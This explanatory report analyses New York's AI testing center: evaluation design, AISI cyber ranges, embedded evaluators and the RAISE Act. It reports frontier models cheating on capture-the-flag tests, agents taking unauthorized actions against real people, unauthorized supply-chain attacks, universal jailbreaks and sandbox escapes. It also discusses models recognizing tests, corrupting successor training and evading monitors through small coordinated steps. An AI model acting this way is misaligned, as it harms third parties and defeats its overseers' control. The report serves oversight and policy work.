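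Research on the limits of AI is less directly related to testing, but it could keep testers from attempting the impossible. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, such as never revealing a password. The theorem rules out a universal safety checker, though researchers can still prove things about individual programs.

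Hell Gate reported that Morrisett's examples at the launch were evaluating companies' guardrails and keeping agents in their sandboxes. For the sandbox work, the center could start with a set of tests that AISI released in March 2026, which measures whether agents can break out.

Wing gave a harder example in remarks to Politico, quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Wing said researchers need new techniques to detect when "swarms of autonomous agents acting independently and without control" are about to do harm, and to prevent it. Most evaluations test one agent in one environment. But if a company runs 100 agents that act independently, and each has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In practice the agents are often copies of one model, so they may all make the same mistake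 at once. They also act on each other's messages, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. A monitor that reads each agent's work separately could miss harm that the group does in small, innocent-looking steps. Methods for testing such groups are much less mature than those for single agents, so the center is more likely to add something new here than by repeating other evaluators' tests.

### How testers build an evaluation

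Testers begin by choosing a risk and stating it precisely enough that a result could count for or against it. "AI could help hackers" is too vague. OpenAI's safety framework is more specific about "Critical", its highest risk level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Testers must still decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "well-protected".

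Next, testers need tasks that approximate the dangerous activity. Questions with known answers take the least effort, but a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to break into a network. In a "capture the flag" task, the model must get past a small system's security to find a hidden string of text. A cyber range is more realistic. The AI Security Institute describes its ranges as simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. Ranges take so long to build that testers can make only a few, and each result is evidence about only one network.

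The testers then fix the setup, including the model's version, tools and instructions, and its limits on time and computing. Much of this work is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. A dangerous model can look safe if testers do too little of it. In February 2026, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast their hacking abilities were growing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a harder AISI test that November. The earlier cap would have ended that run after about 3% of those tokens, and the model might have appeared unable to do the task.

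Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so testers repeat each task. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulation by the AI Security Institute (AISI) of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a test with only one attempt would probably have missed the ability. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI, but if the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

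Testers can also give partial credit, which shows a model's progress toward an ability it doesn't yet have. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Testers must also check how the model got its score. AISI looked for cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models on capture-the-flag tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a model finds the flag by a forbidden shortcut, testers learn something about its behavior but don't measure the skill they wanted to test. The record of a long agent run can fill thousands of pages, so testers use other models to help read it, and then have to check how reliable those models are.

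Finally, the testers compare the result with a human baseline or a threshold. For its "time horizon", which is a human baseline, AISI rates cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, then finds the length of task that a model can complete with, say, 80% reliability. In February AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November.

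The effect of a threshold depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it therefore increased its testing of safeguards. This is the right approach, because a developer that had to act only on proof of danger would benefit from weak tests.

### What 0 successes in 20 trials rules out

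Suppose the center lets an agent attack a mock water utility's network 20 times, and the agent fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)^20. The table shows that chance for several values of p, along with the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of 0 successes in 20 | Chance of at least 1 success in 50 |
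|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 39% |
| 5% | 36% | 92% |
| 10% | 12% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 1% | over 99.9% |

The usual 95% limit is the rate at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 15%. They have good evidence against a rate of 20% but almost none against a rate of 5%. A 5% rate would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying. Whether one could depends on the target, since a real utility might notice the first failure and block further attempts.

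Repeating each task many times does not make up for having few tasks. Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks ten times and succeeds in half of the 100 attempts. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if testers repeated the exercise with new tasks. If the attempts were 100 independent samples, it would be 5 percentage points. But if the model always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five, the repetition adds no information, so the sample is effectively ten tasks and the standard error is about 16 points.

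Small differences between models' scores are therefore often meaningless. When AISI compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on one set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. That gap was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### Abilities, safeguards and behavior

The water utility example is a capability test, which measures what a model can do at its best. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, published a good example in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of those rated Easy by Irregular, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

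The improvement is large, but scores didn't consistently fall as the difficulty rating rose. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on Hard ones. Perhaps people and models find different things hard, or there were few enough challenges for luck to matter. Either way, it would be rash to treat the lack of solved Elite challenges as a safety margin.

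A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold when somebody attacks them, which testers call red-teaming. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what it should refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but 8.5% still got through. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight rewordings.

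Real attempts are not independent in that way. Some requests fail however the user words them, while one good technique can work on almost every request. AISI reported in February 2026 that it had found an automated way to produce such universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. An average refusal rate is a poor measure of that worst case. The center should also report how much time and skill its red team needed to get past the safeguards, and how often the model refused legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It could keep every successful jailbreak and try it again on later models, as OpenAI does with its own.

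A behavioral test examines what a model does without being asked, and the evidence sometimes comes by accident. In July 2026, during routine cyber testing at the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained activity, so they are not 19 independent signs of how such models behave. They are still a serious warning to a new center, because AISI's containment failed despite its years of experience. In October, AISI described the security changes it had made since and said that work remained.

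A model can do better on one kind of test and worse on another. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing forbidden requests, but in AISI's simulations it carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers the target depends on. A center that tested only guardrails would have reported the improvement in refusals and missed the increase in attacks.

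Interpretability research could help explain such behavior. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it works. For example, they can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognize an internal pattern that accompanies false statements that contradict information the model has, and then look for that pattern as the model does other work. They test whether the pattern affects the model's behavior by changing the pattern and seeing whether the behavior changes. These methods can uncover a problem that does not appear in the model's answers. They cannot yet show that a model has no such problems, because researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large model, and a probe that works in one setting may fail in another. They also require access to the model's internals.

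### What formal verification can prove

A test covers only the cases that testers tried, while a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Proofs work best on the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can act only by sending requests to a small program, which checks each request against a list of permitted actions before carrying it out. Researchers could prove that this program never sends data to an address not on the list. The proof would treat the model's output as arbitrary text, so it would require no knowledge of the model and would hold however clever or hostile the model was.

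Such a proof would not cover an address listed by mistake, an unknown second connection, or a processor that leaks secrets through its timing, as in the attack Binghamton's researchers demonstrated in 2016. An agent can also do harm through permitted actions. If it is allowed to email customers, a proof about addresses will not stop it from defrauding them.

Proving that the model itself is safe is much harder. Aims like Wing's "no harm" are too vague to prove, and even exact properties would be hard to prove for models this large. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 simple units, each either on or off for a given input, which allows up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations. The team needed an algorithm that avoided checking most of them. Frontier models have far more units, of more complicated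 kinds.

Researchers can save time by calculating outer limits on what a network might produce instead of its exact outputs. But the limits tend to loosen with each layer, and in a large model they may exclude almost nothing.

### The UK's hardest network test

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of a test close to what New York says it wants to do. AISI describes Zero Energy as its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

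The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and follows many standard defensive practices. In earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section and no other guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), it tested a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. By coincidence, the test began on the day Hochul launched the center.

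| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same reasoning as in the water utility example, its 12 successes in 12 runs put its success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network's defenses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

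The models had several advantages that a real attacker might not have:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with them.
- The network had automated protection but no security team watching and responding. The test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection.
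- One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.

The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

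Testing without safeguards was still the right choice for a capability test. Safeguards can fail, and someone who stole a model could remove them, so governments need to know what the model can do without them. A separate test can measure how well the safeguards work.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. The evidence is strong for what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker for an attack "from start to finish", because the setup error let them skip part of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Wing's work on listing the possible routes into a network was meant to catch unintended paths of this kind, so the center could use its director's method to check its ranges before a test.

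AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It has not yet run other companies' models on the range, so the results do not show whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous.

At the median price, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000, but AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. If five engineers did the same for the center, at $200,000 a year each plus 40% for benefits, their time would cost about $580,000. One test in one field would therefore use nearly a tenth of the $6 million a year that the center's gifts would provide over five years. For this kind of testing, engineers matter much more than Empire AI's GPUs. The center can save some of their time by using AISI's free software,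 which includes the evaluation framework Inspect and a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough.

### How long a result stays useful

AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for a good while, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time AISI used it. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models could handle would have doubled during the five months of construction, and newer models have since improved faster than that.

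Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. The center will face the same problem with fewer people, so it should design ranges that engineers can make harder without rebuilding them, for instance by adding active defenders. It should also keep some tasks secret, because published tasks may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass by using memorized answers.

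Negative results also go out of date, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability or is safe. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the center should report the model version, tools, token limit and number of attempts, and repeat the test if the version, tools or token limit changes substantially.

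## Must AI companies give the center access to their models?

New York law does not require AI companies to let the center test their models. The RAISE Act makes large frontier developers disclose how they use outside testers, but the developers can choose the testers and decide what to show them. The center can pay for public products and download open-weight models, as anyone can, but it needs the developer's consent for further access.

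Two of the duties in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that sets out the amended act, involve outside testers. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so, but it could not invent an outside review, because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

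The bill lets the office that administers the act add reporting and publication requirements. Because that power concerns information, a rule forcing companies to hand over models for testing would probably exceed it.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but lending the model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company could therefore let the center test an unreleased model without first having to publish anything about it.

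The center had not announced any agreement of that kind on its news page by late November.

### Levels of access

Every paying customer has the most basic access, through the company's programming interface. That is enough for question tests, many agent tests and attempts to get past the guardrails. But if the model does not produce a working attack on software, the testers may not know whether it lacked the ability or its safeguards stopped it. The company can also change the product between runs, and because it can see the prompts, it might recognize the test.

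To measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do, testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off, like the ones the AI Security Institute used in its Zero Energy test. Such a version is also more useful to criminals, so companies let only people they trust use it.

Access before release lets the company act on the findings before the public can use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at some stage of training, since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use new models internally long before they release them. A misaligned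 model could, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor.

A fourth level covers the model's reasoning and internals. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The raw text can reveal that a model has recognized a test or is planning to cheat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Testers can study a model's internals without their own copy of it, since the company can run the testers' code on its computers.

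The deepest access is to internal records and staff. Testers can't learn from a model's behavior whether the company monitors all of its own AI agents, who can switch the monitoring off, or what managers did after the last warning. For this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues for putting evaluators inside the companies. It recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

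The center's announced tasks require different levels of access. It could test the guardrails on public models with a paid account, although the companies' terms may restrict this. Its interpretability researchers need access to the models' internals. Its researchers can judge whether a published safety framework is adequate by reading it, but they would need records and interviews to find out whether the company follows it.

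### What the center can do without asking

Open-weight models give researchers several of these levels of access at once, including the ability to remove the safeguards and examine the internals. But researchers cannot see the company's records, and they get the model only when everyone else does.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 that METR did without company involvement. All three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. METR did its listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. If the center relied on open weights, it could do good research but would miss most of the American models that New Yorkers use.

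Public products are easier to get, but their terms of service can prohibit bypassing guardrails, which researchers must do to test them. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred users from bypassing its safety mitigations, and Anthropic's usage policy barred them from jailbreaking its products to get harmful outputs without the company's authorization. The main practical risk is that the company closes a researcher's account in the middle of a study. Criminal charges for breaking the terms alone are much less likely. A federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers who violated websites' terms of service would not be committing a crime under the main federal hacking law.

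In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who tested their products in good faith. New York could go further and make contract terms that restrict testing unenforceable against safety research that follows accepted rules. Doing so would be a much smaller step than compelling access, and it would directly help the center evaluate guardrails. Contracts are mostly a matter of state law, although many technology companies' contracts choose California's.

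### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, two leading companies began giving outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

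OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Goodfire will study models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared its role to contract work.

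Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of the other two arrangements in some detail. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Team and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto findings |
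| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, six weeks | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

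Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the risks of models that only the company uses. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

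Mowshowitz quotes an unusual rule about Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. If, for example, an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but OpenAI could also use it to keep a true and embarrassing fact out of a report.

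OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a software flaw before they disclose it. A delay that long would be reasonable for a working jailbreak, but if the finding concerned a released model's dangerous abilities, the public would use the model for three months without knowing about them.

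The companies seem to have given up some control under pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that they had sought a large say over what evaluators could publish, even after both had publicly promised editorial independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that they wanted strict control until at least 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off on reports by new ones. The New York center might well start as a new evaluator, subject to that sign-off.

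### How much did METR get to publish?

Two reports on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November give an early indication of what deep access produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

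In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic let METR publish a judgment that was less reassuring than Anthropic's own. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is still an improvement if METR has less reason to slant its conclusions.

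In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued that METR wasn't much of a check because it had too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties. The objection about authority is the strongest, and it would also apply to New York's center.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's AI safety program fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No law required OpenAI to keep the promise or explain the difference.

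If the center wants similar access, its statewide network may be a handicap. A company can vet six people and put them in one office, but it will be much more reluctant to share secrets with 80 researchers at many institutions. The center should probably limit confidential work to a small team.

### The audit New York dropped

As introduced by Assembly member Alex Bores in March 2025, the RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor would have had to examine more than the company's public statements, but the bill would not have given outsiders a general right to test models.

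Legislators removed the clause before both houses passed the bill that June. The version they passed still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The 2026 bill, which Bores also introduced, replaced that version and has no such rule. Companies instead describe outside checking in their own documents. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from a similar bill, SB 53, in 2025.

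In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Schwab (2026) argues for adding a stronger requirement to the act. Schwab's best argument is that developers have an incentive to promise little in their safety frameworks, because failing to follow them breaks the law. An auditor who checked only compliance would then give a good report to a company with low standards.

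Schwab therefore proposes four kinds of assessment. Assessors would check whether the company follows its framework, repeat its capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough. An independent body would accredit the assessors, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to keep the findings from regulators. Assessments would take place before very large training runs, at intervals after release, and after serious incidents. The center could do the capability tests and the attacks on safeguards well. Judging frameworks would be harder because, as Schwab admits, there is no authoritative standard for a good one.

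The post cites disasters in other industries, including Enron, to support compulsory assessment. Enron is an awkward example because the law already required it to have an outside auditor. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron, and it missed or tolerated the fraud. The case is a good argument for pairing any mandate with strict rules about who chooses and pays the assessor.

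*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because some of what matters is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

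The paper ranks audits by four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information and assess the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but according to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The center is guaranteed only the access that the public has, which is not enough for an AAL-2 audit.

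Brundage and colleagues recommend eight next steps, including accreditation, a body to oversee the auditors, safe harbors and audit requirements in public purchasing. A general legal duty is not among them. Purchasing may be New York's most practical option. The state could refuse to buy a company's AI products for sensitive uses unless the company let qualified outsiders test them.

### The objections to compulsory access

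Trade secrets are the companies' main concern. Evaluators who have worked inside one company could take what they learned to a rival, and Reuters reported that companies were discussing whether to have their own employees watch the evaluators. The same facts can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk, such as a training method that makes a model much more capable. Redacting them protects the secret but keeps the evidence from the public. A sensible compromise is to give the full report to a regulator and a redacted one to everyone else, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases.

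New York's Freedom of Information Law applies to public universities such as Binghamton, which gives the center a legal problem that METR does not have. The law lets universities withhold trade secrets, but a company might not want to rely on that exception holding up each time someone requested its documents. The amended RAISE Act exempts the incident reports and certain risk assessments that developers send to the state, but not material that a company gives the center. The legislature should consider adding an exemption for that material.

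Security is a stronger objection than trade secrets, because nobody could take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. But it applies mainly to sending copies outside the company. Testers can do nearly everything on the developer's computers, and GovAI argues that embedding them at the company allows deeper access under tighter security. The center should not ask to keep a closed model's weights on Empire AI's computers until Empire AI can show that it protects sensitive data well.

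The cost looks manageable for companies of this size. If an experienced evaluator costs $280,000 a year with benefits, a team of five would cost $1.4 million. That is about 0.3% of annual revenue for a company at the act's $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The company's own engineers would also have to prepare models, tools and records, but even if their work made the total several times higher, the cost would not be a good reason to exempt the company.

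It is harder to say who should pay. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The state and donors fund the center, which answers the objection to company funding but raises others.

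The shortage of assessors is the best argument against an immediate mandate. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If ten developers each needed a team of six, that would take 60 people, about a tenth of the technical AI safety researchers in McAleese's worldwide count. If companies had to hire auditors before enough qualified people were available, they would end up with consultants who work from checklists. A mandate that took effect in two or three years would be more realistic, and training people for it would be one of the most useful things the center could do.

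### Can a tester who needs permission be independent?

If the center chooses its own methods and writes its own reports, its testing meets the usual definition of independent. But the company would still decide which model the center tested, for how long, and whether it could test the next one, so the center would have a reason to be lenient if it wanted to return.

Relying on companies' permission for access can mislead the public even when every report is honest. Suppose that five of ten companies have good safeguards and five have bad ones, and only the good five invite the center in. All of its reports would be favorable and accurate, but anyone who generalized from them would wrongly conclude that the whole industry had good safeguards.

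The center could withstand losing access to a company's models better than an organization that exists to evaluate frontier models. Most of its researchers have university posts and other work, so the center would survive even if a study had to end. It can therefore insist on the same published terms with every company, and it should, including the right to disclose which requests were refused. It should also keep testing public products whether or not their makers cooperate, so that no company can avoid scrutiny by refusing access. A yearly list of the companies that refused would help legislators decide whether to bring back the audit they dropped in 2025.

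## What does the RAISE Act require, and what part will the center play in enforcing it?

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will make developers of frontier models publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register, publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The act gives the center no part in enforcement, but its researchers can read the frameworks, test the models and tell the state what they find.

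### How the act changed after it passed

Many summaries of the act describe rules that the legislature has since repealed. Both houses passed one version in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass amendments the two had negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the replacement in January 2026, and Bores introduced it in the State Assembly. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

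The amended act no longer bars large developers from releasing a frontier model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A developer could release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous without breaking the act, as long as its framework allowed the release and it made the required disclosures truthfully. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422. Violations* (2026), a page on a legal research site, still gives the $10 million figure.

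They also dropped a rule on distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The old version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, even if its own training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

Other changes made the act stricter. Critical harm originally meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Legislators also created DIGIT and required large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally.

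The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the approach of both laws "trust but verify". New York's act relies more on trust than on verification, because developers write their own safety rules and report on their own compliance.

### Which developers and models count

The 10^26 operations that define a frontier model include those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material changes the developer makes after the original training run. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

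Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a technology giant is large under the act. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would not qualify as large, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

The act applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a California company with customers in New York has to comply. Read literally, the act would also apply to a foreign developer whose open-weight frontier model was running on Empire AI's machines in Buffalo, though the state would have trouble collecting a penalty from a developer with no American assets.

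Accredited New York universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and so is the Empire AI consortium. Empire AI would need about nine years to train a frontier model on all its present machines, but the exemption could still matter because some of the center's safeguard tests may involve training an open-weight frontier model further. The act counts later training together with the original run, so a lawyer could argue that the researchers had made a frontier model of their own. Without the exemption, Columbia, which has several billion dollars in annual revenue, might then count as a large frontier developer.

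The exemption is less certain to cover a test that a researcher ran at DIGIT's request, since that might not be "academic research". This is of little concern for SUNY, a public university system, because the act's duties fall on a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. Columbia and Cornell are private, so the duties could apply to them. DIGIT should settle the point in its rules before it asks their researchers for help.

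### What developers must do

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review it every year; publish and justify a material change within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model |
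| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | In the same report |
| Send DIGIT summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to DIGIT | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | Before operating a frontier model in New York; renew every two years |

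All frontier developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models.

A safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the developer takes when a model reaches one, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the measures must be, so a company can comply by describing a low standard in detail.

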